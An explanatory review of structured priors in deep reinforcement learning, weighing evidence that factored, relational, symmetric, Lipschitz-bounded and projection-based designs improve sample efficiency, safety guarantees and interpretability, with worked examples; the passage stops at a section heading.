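# Structured priors in deep reinforcement learning: the evidence on safety and interpretability

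## What are structured priors in deep reinforcement learning, and what was claimed for them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions or estimates how good they are. Such agents have beaten champions at Go, played video games and controlled robots. But they usually need a great deal of training experience, and people have trouble working out why a trained network acts as it does.

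A structured prior is knowledge that a designer builds into an agent, before or during training, about how a problem or its solution breaks into parts. The parts might be objects on a screen, the joints of a robot arm or the stages of a delivery. The best-supported benefit is sample efficiency, meaning that the agent reaches a given reward with less experience. Many researchers also say that structure makes agents easier to understand and safer, but evidence of sample efficiency does little to support either claim.

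### A ring of ten computers

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) describes a system administrator who looks after a network of machines, for example ten machines in a ring. Each machine is either working or down, and is much more likely to fail if the one before it is down. At every step the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing, and she earns a fixed sum for each working machine.

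The state is the complete list of which machines are up and which are down. Ten yes-or-no entries give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. There are eleven actions (ten reboots, plus doing nothing), and the reward at each step is the number of working machines. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward that a policy collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

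$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. Together with the states, actions and rewards, they form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Someone who knew all the probabilities could in principle compute the best policy without trying any actions. A reinforcement learning agent starts without them, so it has to learn by rebooting machines and observing what happens.

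### Why structure saves experience

An agent with no prior information about the ring must treat each of the 1,024 states separately. For each action, its transition table has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 probabilities.

Now suppose the designer tells the agent that each machine's next condition depends only on its own condition and that of the machine before it. Two yes-or-no variables make four situations, so four numbers describe a machine and 40 describe the ring. Guestrin and colleagues give values for them. If the administrator leaves a machine alone, its chance of working at the next step is 0.95 when it and its predecessor are both up, and 0.475 when it is up but its predecessor is down. A machine that is already down comes back with probability 0.0475 if its predecessor is up and 0.0238 if not. To get the probability of a whole next state, the agent multiplies ten such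 numbers, one per machine:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{10} P_i(s'_i \mid s_i, s_{i-1}, a)$$

A reboot simply replaces the four numbers for that machine with 1.

The gain grows quickly with the number of machines. Twenty machines have over a million states and about 1.1 trillion transition probabilities per action, but the structured description needs only 80 numbers. It also lets the agent learn more from each step in the ring, because every step yields one piece of evidence about every machine. The agent will meet each machine's four situations again and again, whereas it would never visit most of the million states.

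The theory behind this concerns regret, the total reward that a learner gives up, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) starts from the known result that any algorithm meant for all MDPs will, on some of them, have a regret of at least the order of $\sqrt{SAT}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the elapsed time. Such an algorithm can therefore need on the order of $S \times A$ steps to find a good policy, which is about 11,000 for ten machines and 22 million for twenty. The paper then proves that if the problem factors as the ring does, regret need only grow polynomially with the number of parameters in the factored description, which may be exponentially smaller than the number of states.

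The proof assumes that both of the algorithms Osband and Van Roy analyse are given the graph of which variables influence which, and that both can call a separate planner, which can take exponential time in the worst case. Real problems also rarely factor perfectly. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require a perfect factorization. It lets the designer cut weak dependencies, with some loss of optimality. In favourable cases, the number of samples its methods need grows with the size of the largest component, rather than with the sum of the sizes of all the components, as in earlier results for factored problems.

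All of these results concern reward, and none of the 40 numbers marks a state as dangerous. Suppose machines 3 and 8 hold the only two copies of a hospital's records, so losing both at once would be a disaster. The agent can use the transition probabilities to estimate how likely that is, but not whether it matters. The reward doesn't distinguish this loss either, because the administrator earns the same eight payments whichever two machines are down. Someone has to specify separately that this state is dangerous.

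### The kinds of structure

*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2024) is the most complete survey of the field. It treats structure as side information, meaning the designer's knowledge of how the problem decomposes, beyond what is needed to define the MDP. It places structure on a spectrum with four kinds: latent, factored, relational and modular.

Latent structure is the loosest kind of structured prior, because the designer assumes only that the problem has some compact hidden description and leaves a network to learn it. The standard example is DreamerV3, the agent introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It compresses what it observes into a recurrent memory and a set of discrete variables, and learns to predict how this hidden state will change after each action. As *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in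 Atari Pong* (2026) explains, the agent then trains its policy on the predicted sequences of states instead of on pixels. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. Its successor Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), also improves its policy inside a learned model. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual hidden variables, so the structure gives little direct help in understanding the agent.

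With factored structure, the designer splits the state, action or reward into separate variables, as in the 40-number ring, and may declare some of them independent. Among deep agents, Mohan and colleagues list the action-branching networks that Tavakoli and colleagues proposed in 2018. In these, one shared network feeds a separate output branch for each dimension of the action. For a robot arm with six joints and five settings per joint, branching needs 30 outputs, while a network that scored every combination would need 15,625.

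Relational structure also describes how the parts relate to one another. A relation takes two or more entities and returns, for example, a distance or a true-or-false statement ("machine 3 feeds machine 4"). If the same rule governs every connected pair of machines, the 40 numbers shrink to four, and those four still apply if someone plugs in an eleventh machine. The Symbolic Networks of Garg and colleagues share parameters in this way, turning each problem into a graph and training one set of parameters for the whole family. *Vejde* (2025) presents a more recent graph-based agent. It also distinguishes relational agents from those whose input is a list of objects with no relations between them, which count as factored on this scheme. Object-list agents spare the designer from defining relations, but they typically compare every object with every other, which scales badly. Golivand, Shindo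 and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* that relational methods require strong assumptions about the structure of the problem.

Modular structure is at the far end, with separate policies, value estimates or networks each handling one part of the task. The task can be divided by region of the state space, by stage in time or by function within a single policy. Mu and colleagues' two-step hybrid policy is a small example of division by function, in which one module discards actions and another chooses among the rest. Divisions in time often use options, which are policies with their own starting and ending conditions. A higher-level controller picks an option, and a lower-level one carries it out.

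Two more forms of prior matter for what follows, although neither has its own row in the survey. One is symmetry. If the ten machines are identical, moving every machine's condition one place round the ring produces essentially the same problem. The value of a state should then stay the same (invariance), and the best action should shift with the state, for example from rebooting machine 3 to rebooting machine 4 (equivariance). A network with this property built in has only 108 different situations to learn about instead of 1,024. The homomorphic networks of van der Pol and colleagues build such symmetries into ordinary network layers.

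The other is the programmatic policy, which is a short program, a set of rules or a decision tree, such as "if machine 3 is down, reboot it; otherwise reboot the first failed machine after it". In 2018, Verma and colleagues searched for policies in a human-readable language of this kind. Mohan and colleagues list that work under modular policies in one table and under both latent and modular policies in another, which suggests that the categories are not firm.

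### Four goals, two of them hard to measure

Mohan and colleagues write that designers add structure in pursuit of four goals. They measure sample efficiency formally, by counting the steps at which the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than some margin $\epsilon$. A faster learner has fewer such steps. They measure generalization by subtracting the return on the test tasks from the return on the training tasks, so a small gap is good.

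They offer no formal metric for interpretability, arguing that any such metric would be partly subjective and might give different answers in different environments. Instead, they use definitions from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a paper about supervised learning in which Lipton complained that the term had "no formal technical meaning" while many authors simply declared their models interpretable.

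Lipton's first notion is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. This depends on the model's size as well as its form. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a large model can take little effort to use once. A decision tree for the ring might ask about each machine in turn, so anyone could reach a single decision by following ten questions, even though hardly anyone could hold all 1,024 branches in mind.

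Decomposability is the second: each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation of its own. The inputs have to pass this test as well, so a simple rule over obscure features fails it. Even when every part has a label, the label can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may show vaccination raising or lowering the risk of flu depending on whether the other features include signs of old age or weak immunity. (His third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns what people can prove about the training procedure, and matters less for judging a finished agent.)

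*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these terms, though it calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. For reinforcement learning, Glanois, Weng and colleagues doubt in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that it is useful to ask whether a whole agent is simulatable, since few practical agents would be. They prefer to ask this separately of the inputs, the model of the environment and the decision rule. That seems right, but it means a paper can truthfully call its agent interpretable when only one component is readable.

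Safety, the fourth goal, is formally defined as maximizing the expected return subject to constraints, each of which keeps some quantity below a threshold. Mohan and colleagues allow constraints on averages as well as on individual states and actions, and their verbal definition also allows for "reasonable system performance". The choice of quantity matters a great deal, because a limit on the average number of accidents is much weaker than a rule that no accident may happen.

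In the ring network, a policy with a safety guarantee can have a much worse average score than one without. Take the specification "machines 3 and 8 are never both down". A policy that starts with machine 3 working and reboots it at every step is certain to satisfy this, because a reboot always works in the model and so machine 3 is never down. But this policy runs the network very badly. Machine 4 would be up slightly less than half the time, and the machines further round the ring even less often. An agent that learns from reward alone will do better by rebooting machines that have failed. However, at any step when machines 3 and 8 are both up and it reboots neither, each has at least a 5% chance of failing, so the agent runs at least a 1 in 400 risk of losing both at once, however high its average score.

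The guarantee's weak point is its assumption about reboots. If one real reboot in a thousand fails, the proof still holds for the model but no longer covers the network. A safety guarantee here means a proof that a stated specification holds, in every case or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. A shield blocks actions that are too risky according to a model, so it depends on that model in the same way.

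### What the survey's tables contain

The claims for structure are broad. Glanois and colleagues describe their subject as methods for achieving structure in reinforcement learning, "which consequently enhances interpretability", and want policies that people can inspect before deployment "for safety and verifiability reasons". Mohan and colleagues call relational abstractions "an excellent choice for interpretability". They cite two papers in support, but all they report about the second is that tracking distances between objects improved performance. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents combining logic with neural learning as a way to improve interpretability and generalization.

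How much work stands behind each claim? Mohan and colleagues sort the literature into seven tables, one for each way of putting structure into an agent, such as abstracting the state, changing the training objective or designing a special network. Every table has a column for each of the four goals. Counting every citation in every cell, so that a paper in three cells counts three times, gives these totals:

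| Kind of structure | Sample efficiency | Generalization | Interpretability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 49 | 64 | 4 | 8 |
| Factored | 47 | 45 | 14 | 7 |
| Relational | 35 | 34 | 14 | 0 |
| Modular | 48 | 42 | 20 | 1 |
| All | 179 | 185 | 52 | 16 |

Of the 105 rows in the seven tables, 77 have at least one citation in the efficiency column, 84 in the generalization column, 41 in the interpretability column and 10 in the safety column. The safety column is blank in three of the tables. The 16 safety citations come from 13 papers, and nine of those citations are in the table about changing the training objective.

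These numbers measure how much attention researchers have given each goal. A citation in the interpretability column means that the surveyors judged a paper to have pursued interpretability, and that judgment may rest on the paper's own claims. Zambaldi and colleagues, for example, claimed better interpretability for their 2018 relational agent. The survey leaves out theory and multi-agent systems, and it stops in early 2024. It also excludes plenty of research on safe reinforcement learning that makes no use of structure. Where cells are blank, the surveyors looked for work joining structure to safety and found none, but this doesn't show that structure is unhelpful.

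Still, the distribution of citations fits poorly with the usual argument that structure makes an agent readable and that readability makes it safe. Relational and modular designs account for 34 of the 52 interpretability citations but just one of the 16 safety citations. Only two papers, Gillen and Byl (2021) and Zhang et al. (2021), are cited for both.

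## What does a structural prior guarantee by itself?

An ordinary neural network's behavior depends almost entirely on its training, so a good test result may not hold after more training. Some architectures, however, have a mathematical property for every setting of their weights, whatever the reward and however badly training goes. The main examples are symmetry, bounded sensitivity to the input, stability, and hard limits on each action. Researchers have proofs for all of these, but some proofs cover only the network, while others also cover the world it acts in, and that difference matters a great deal for safety.

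### Symmetry

In CartPole, a standard test problem, a cart has to keep a pole balanced by pushing left or right. A pole that leans left calls for the mirror image of the response to one that leans right. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, build this knowledge into the network. Let $S_g$ be a symmetry's effect on the state (in CartPole it reverses the sign of the cart's position, the pole's angle and both velocities) and $A_g$ its effect on the actions (it swaps left and right). An equivariant policy satisfies

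$$\pi(S_g\, s) = A_g\, \pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and symmetry } g$$

where $\pi(s)$ lists the probability of each action.

Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$. The designer allows only those tables that the following averaging leaves unchanged:

$$\bar W = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} A_g^{-1}\, W\, S_g$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. A one-layer CartPole network normally has eight weights and two biases. After averaging, the weights for pushing left are the negatives of those for pushing right, and the two biases are equal, so five free numbers remain. These can take any values during training without breaking the symmetry, and a stack of such layers also preserves it.

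Van der Pol and colleagues found that equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones on CartPole, a grid-world chase and Pong, though the difference on Breakout was much smaller. They didn't test safety, but they warn in their impact statement that learned control strategies are hard to verify and could cause accidents on physical systems.

The formula guarantees consistency. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) proves that, in a problem with the symmetry and a finite number of steps, an equivariant policy has the same expected return in matching states. A policy that drops the pole whenever it leans left will therefore also drop it whenever it leans right.

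This could still help a tester, who would need to check only one state from each matching group, or 108 states instead of 1,024 in the ring of ten computers. But the shortcut works only if the danger has the same symmetry as the network. In the ring it doesn't, because losing machines 3 and 8 destroys the hospital's records, while losing 4 and 9 is a nuisance. When all ten machines are up, moving every machine's condition one place round leaves the state unchanged, so an equivariant policy must give all ten reboots the same probability, which is at most 1 in 10. It therefore can't reboot machine 3 at every step, the policy that was certain to keep one copy of the records. Whatever its weights, it has at least a 0.8 chance of rebooting neither machine 3 nor machine 8, so its risk of losing both copies at the next step is at least 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 500.

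The other weak point is the assumption that the world has the symmetry at all. Rewards and transition probabilities must be identical in matching states, and real robots have joint limits, walls and obstacles. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, work out how much a violation can matter. They compare the true problem with a version averaged over all the symmetries. Let $Q^*$ be the best return available after a given action in a given state, $\epsilon_R$ the error in the reward there and $\epsilon_P$ the error in the transition probabilities. Then

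$$\max\,\lvert Q^*_{\text{true}} - Q^*_{\text{averaged}}\rvert \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max\left(\epsilon_R + 2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P\right)$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. An error in one place can thus spread to the values of states far away.

This bound is a weak guarantee. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $V_{\max} = 10$. If an obstacle blocks one move while the three rotated copies of that move stay free, the move succeeds three times in four in the averaged problem, so $\epsilon_P = 0.75$ and the bound is 135. Returns lie between −10 and 10, so the gap could never exceed 20 anyway. To guarantee a gap of at most 1, the designer would need $\epsilon_P$ below about 0.6% everywhere.

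Experiments suggest that strict equivariance can hurt performance when the environment breaks the assumed symmetry. Chang and colleagues built a grid world in which the agent receives its own coordinates and the goal's, but no information about fixed obstacles. As they added obstacles, the return of the strictly equivariant agent fell much faster than that of any other agent, including one with no symmetry built in. On a simulated UR5e robot arm, strict equivariance made training unstable or caused it to collapse. But it was among the best choices in the Swimmer task, where the symmetry is nearly exact.

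Their remedy is to train two predictors of the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the two disagree strongly, a learned switch hands control to an unconstrained network. This worked well on most tasks but required extra computation. The guarantee no longer holds, however, because the theory assumes a perfect switch and the real one is learned from data. All of these results measure return, so they don't show how often each agent ran into something it shouldn't have.

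### Bounded sensitivity

A policy has a Lipschitz bound $L$ if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\lVert \pi(x_1) - \pi(x_2) \rVert \le L\, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

With a bound of 2, a sensor error of 0.05 changes the action by at most 0.1, whether or not the action was correct. A policy that always drives at full speed, regardless of its sensor readings, has a bound of zero, the best possible score.

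Computing a network's exact sensitivity is intractable in general, so designers work with an upper bound. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors bounds the sensitivity of the whole network. Spectral normalization, the simplest method, divides each layer's weights by its factor, so that the product is 1, and then scales the result to the chosen bound. The bound always holds, but the network is usually less sensitive than it allows, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most. The newer Sandwich layer bounds the weights and the nonlinear step between them jointly, which constrains the individual weight matrices much less.

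Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested both. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy switches the motor between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, so a tiny measurement error near the switching point can reverse the torque. A Sandwich policy with a bound of 4 scored −157, against −153 for an ordinary network (closer to zero is better). When the experimenters delayed the sensor readings by a tenth of a second, or altered them by up to 0.11 in the most damaging way, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum up. Tightening the bound to 3 hurt performance.

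They also played Pong, where the best possible score is 21 and a negative score is a loss. The last column below gives the smallest change to the screen images that made each policy lose, measured as a single overall distance.

| Policy | Bound | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | already losing |
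| Spectral normalization | 60 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 20.6 | 58.1 |

With a bound of 10, the Sandwich policy scored about half a point lower and withstood attacks ten times as large. The bound alone doesn't explain this, because the two policies with a bound of 60 have the same guarantee, yet the spectrally normalized one fell to a smaller attack than the ordinary network did. It barely won its games even without an attack, so a small one was enough. The attack sizes are also measurements from a search for damaging changes, and a better search might find smaller ones.

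Some robotics work instead encourages smoothness by penalizing the policy during training for reacting sharply to small changes in its input. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) describes this approach for humanoid robots. The penalty makes sharp reactions less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a guarantee of smoothness has to come from the architecture.

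Even then, the Lipschitz bound covers only one decision at a time. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly different state, which leads to another slightly different action, and the bound doesn't prevent these differences from growing. To rule that out, a designer needs to know something about the system the policy controls.

### Controllers that can't destabilize the system

Consider a system that drifts away from its target by 20% per step if nobody acts:

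$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the target, $u$ the action and $w$ an unpredictable push. An engineer's simple controller, $u = -0.7x$, reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5, so disturbances die out. Residual reinforcement learning, a popular way to improve on such a controller, adds a correction learned by a network. If the network learns to add $0.6x$, the factor becomes 1.1. The error then grows by a factor of 117 over fifty steps but only 1.6 over five, so a short training run may not reveal the problem.

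The Youla parameterization, which control engineers have used for linear systems since the 1970s, avoids this by changing what the network receives. A model predicts each measurement, and the learned part reacts only to the surprise, meaning the difference between the actual measurement and the prediction. In the example the surprise is simply the last push, so the system becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + q\,w_{t-1} + w_t$$

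for some learned number $q$. A large $q$ makes a bad controller but never an unstable one, because the network's own actions don't feed back into its input.

Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, extend this to neural networks with memory. They prove that for linear systems, and for nonlinear ones whose full state the controller can measure, the method yields exactly the controllers under which different starting points lead to the same path. They show by counterexample that this can fail when the system is nonlinear, partly hidden and disturbed. The paths then stay within a tube whose width depends on the size of the disturbances.

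In one experiment, residual policies looked stable over the 100-second training period but diverged in longer tests, while the Youla policies stayed stable and came close to optimal performance. The Youla structure therefore did not visibly reduce reward, but it requires the designer to have a controller that already works and a correct model for the predictions. Limits on the size of the action remained soft in these experiments, and one trained policy briefly exceeded them.

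Suppose the true growth factor in the example is 1.3 and the model uses 1.2. The surprise now contains a little of the state, so the network's actions affect later surprises. The system is stable only for $q$ between −10 and 4, rather than for every $q$. Barbara and colleagues handle this kind of error by also putting a Lipschitz bound on the learned part. On a simplified cart-pole with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, the bounded policies stayed stable over the whole range, while an unprotected residual policy failed for light poles. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) starts from a linear controller and parameterizes nonlinear ones that stabilize the system locally, so its stability guarantee applies only near the operating point.

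### Projecting each action onto a permitted set

Another approach lets the network propose any action and then corrects it. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, use a Lyapunov function $V$, which works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If $V$ keeps falling fast enough, the system must approach the target. At each state $x$, they compute the set of actions that make $V$ fall at a required rate under the worst disturbance allowed:

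$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{\,u : \dot V(x) \le -\alpha V(x) \text{ for every allowed disturbance}\,\}$$

The final layer of the network replaces the proposed action with the closest member of this set. For example, suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $u + w$, where the disturbance $w$ is at most 20% of $x$, and take $V = x^2$ and $\alpha = 1$. At $x = 1$ the permitted actions are −0.7 and below, so the layer leaves a proposed action of −1.2 unchanged but replaces −0.3 with −0.7. Unlike a shield that blocks actions from outside, this layer is part of the policy, and gradients can pass through it during training.

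Donti and colleagues' method requires the matrices that describe the system and a bound on everything those matrices miss. For the cart-pole and a small quadrotor, the bound holds only near the balance point, so the researchers chose starting positions from which the controlled system provably never leaves that region. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the projection, and for a robust linear controller. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary conditions and the second is for disturbances chosen to do the most harm.

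| Task | PPO | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |
| Synthetic system 1 | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic system 2 | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |

In ordinary conditions, the projection raised PPO's loss by 57% on the first synthetic system, by about 17% on the cart-pole and by 8% or less on the other three tasks. The increase was larger for a planner that knew the true dynamics, whose loss on the cart-pole rose from 3.6 to 9.7. The microgrid row also shows that a stable policy can still perform poorly. Under the worst disturbances, the projected policy remained stable, as the theorem guarantees, but its loss was nine times that of the linear controller.

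Projection can also make learning harder. In the simple case above, proposals of −0.3, 0 and 5 all become −0.7 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which was closest to acceptable. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They find that it does more damage when the projection is part of the policy than when the agent treats it as part of the environment. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction largely fixes the problem. *HardNet* (2024) proves that networks with such a layer can still approximate any function that satisfies the constraints. This shows that a good policy exists within the class, but not that training will find it.

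Many safety rules, such as "stay in the lane" or "don't hit the wall", don't involve approaching a target. They are difficult to enforce because an action can be harmless now but make a violation unavoidable later. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from a wall, has broken no rule. But if its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs all 40 metres to stop, so any delay in braking would cause a crash. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with a backup policy. Their projection layer permits only actions after which the backup policy could still bring the system, without breaking a rule on the way, to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it.

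The backup policy is also a trained network, but it needs no separate proof because the layer simulates the escape route it would take at every step. A better backup policy lets the layer allow more actions. If the backup braked only half as hard, the car could go no faster than 14 m/s at that distance from the wall. The method finds the best policy among those that its backup can keep safe, which may be worse than the best safe policy. In tests on lane keeping and on a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, Yun and colleagues report 100% safety and better performance than every method they compared.

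The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, that the system starts in a state from which escape is possible, and that corrections come often enough. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes actually slow the car by only 4 m/s per second. The car now needs 50 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at about 9 m/s even though every action passed the layer's check.

### The unseen pit

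A proved property can also prevent an agent from acting safely. Suppose an agent sees only where its target is relative to itself, and in two states the target is 3 m to the right. In one state the floor between them is solid, and in the other there is a pit that the agent can't see. The agent's input is identical in both states, so it heads right with the same probability in both. To be sure of avoiding the pit, it must never take the direct route, even when the floor is solid.

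More training doesn't help, and neither does a heavy penalty for falling, because no function gives two different outputs for the same input. In general, the actions that are safe for an input $o$ are only those that are safe in every state that looks like $o$:

$$U_{\text{safe}}(o) = \bigcap_{s \,:\, o(s) = o} U_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The agent could always take a detour, but it would then fall into the pit in a third state, where the pit is on the detour. If there are enough such states, the only safe action is to stand still.

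Designers want the property that causes this, because an agent that works with relative positions can learn a response once and use it anywhere. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that their agent ORBiT, which represents each object relative to an anchor such as the player, has identical action probabilities in any two scenes that differ only by a shift. The invariance does no harm if the pit is on the list of objects. A shift of the scene then has to include the pit, so the two states above no longer look the same to the agent.

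The grid world of Chang and colleagues is a close experimental match for the pit example, except that their agent receives its own coordinates. An unconstrained network can therefore learn where the fixed obstacles are. The network's symmetry hinders this learning, so switching it off helps. In the pit example, no change to the network can help because the input lacks the necessary information.

The other properties don't by themselves keep the agent out of the pit either. If a sensor reading rises by 0.05 at the pit's edge, an agent moving right at 1 m/s with a Lipschitz bound of 2 can slow only to 0.9 m/s in response. A stabilizing controller moves the agent steadily closer to its target, and therefore closer to the pit. A projection layer would stop the agent only if someone had included the pit in the layer's model.

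### Which of these are safety properties?

Equivariance and bounded sensitivity are not safety properties, because they describe the network and do not specify which states are dangerous. But they can extend a safety result established by other means. If a policy is safe from one state, and both the dynamics and the set of forbidden states share the network's symmetry, then the policy is safe from every state to which the symmetry maps that one. If the network's sensitivity is bounded by $L$, and the action for a correct sensor reading lies at least a distance $m$ inside the safe set, then the action remains safe at that step under a sensor error of up to $m/L$. For example, with $L = 2$ and $m = 0.3$, the policy can tolerate errors of up to 0.15.

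Stability is a property of the network and the controlled system together. Some specifications, such as "the grid returns to its normal operating point", require exactly this. But a stable system may move away from its target before it settles. The usual definition allows the deviation after $t$ steps to be up to $\beta\alpha^t$ times the initial one, with $\alpha$ below 1. If $\beta = 3$, a drone that starts 1 m from its target may first drift to almost 3 m away, and could hit a wall at 2 m. Safety also requires the whole route to stay clear of danger. A Lyapunov function $V$ can help show this. Since $V$ never rises along the route, the system can't reach any state where $V$ is higher than it was at the start, so the system is safe if every forbidden state has a higher $V$ than the starting state.

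Only a projection that always leaves the agent a way to avoid forbidden states, as in the method of Yun and colleagues, guarantees safety by itself. Even this guarantee depends on a list of forbidden states and an accurate model of the dynamics, which the architecture doesn't provide.

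## Can people see why a relational or object-based agent acts as it does?

A built-in symmetry or a bound on sensitivity holds whatever a network has learned, so it can't explain why a trained agent made a particular mistake. Explaining that requires looking inside the agent. Relational and object-based designs should make this easier because they compute with things people recognize, such as keys, paddles and distances. Some researchers map what a network attends to, while others require the agent to base every decision on named quantities. Attention maps have suggested plausible explanations, but researchers have rarely tested them. Named quantities have exposed a fault in agents that play Pong, which the usual heat maps had not revealed.

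### Keys, locks and attention

Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a puzzle called Box-World to test whether agents can reason about relations. The agent moves around a room of 12 × 12 pixels that contains colored keys and locked boxes. A key works once and only on a lock of its own color. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem, which is the goal. Opening a box that leads to a dead end loses the level. An agent with a yellow key may face two yellow locks and have to work out which one leads towards the gem.

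The network first turns the image into a grid of small regions, each with a list of numbers that describes its contents and position. Each region counts as an entity, and nobody tells the network which ones contain keys or locks. A step called self-attention then lets every entity collect information from every other, however far apart they are. For each entity $i$ the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ (which has nothing to do with the keys in the game) and a value $v_i$. It then calculates

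$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of entity $i$'s attention that goes to entity $j$, and $a_i$ is what entity $i$ collects. Suppose a yellow key has a score ($q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$) of 3 with the yellow lock, 1 with a blue lock and 0 with the agent's own position, and that nothing else is in the room. The weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network makes several such comparisons in parallel, called heads, and can repeat the whole step before ordinary layers choose a move.

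After training, agents with this module solved more than 98% of the levels. Agents that instead used ordinary convolutional layers, which combine only neighboring regions at each step, solved fewer than 75%. The gap was much wider on unfamiliar levels. In training, the agents never had to open more than four boxes in sequence. On levels that required six, eight or ten, the relational agent solved more than 88%, while the ordinary agent solved 5% at six boxes and none at eight or ten. On levels that required a key and lock pairing that was never needed in training, the relational agent solved 97% and the ordinary agent 13%.

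The module made less difference in seven small tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II. The relational agent beat a human grandmaster's score on four tasks and the ordinary agent on two, though the ordinary agent was slightly better at gathering minerals and gas. Zambaldi and colleagues also trained agents to control two soldiers and then tested them with five. The results varied widely between runs, and the relational agent's advantage shrank in larger networks.

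The claim of interpretability rests on the weights $w_{ij}$, which Zambaldi and colleagues drew as arrows between objects. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent. Because a key and its lock have the same color, the first head might have just paired similar pixels. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with an input encoding that made the pairing arbitrary. Keys still attended to the locks they opened, and locks to their keys, which is good evidence that the network had learned which key fits which lock.

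It is weaker evidence about why the agent moves as it does. The hard decision in Box-World is which of two matching locks to open, and arrows to both show only the available options. A large weight also needn't mean a large influence, because the network multiplies each weight by a value. If one number in the value list is 0.1 for the yellow lock above and 5 for the blue one, the yellow lock contributes 0.08 and the blue lock 0.57, about seven times as much, even though the arrow to the yellow lock is far thicker. Later layers combine the results further, and one keeps only the largest value of each feature across the room. Zambaldi and colleagues did not test whether altering the weights changed the agent's moves.

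### Changing the game to test a map

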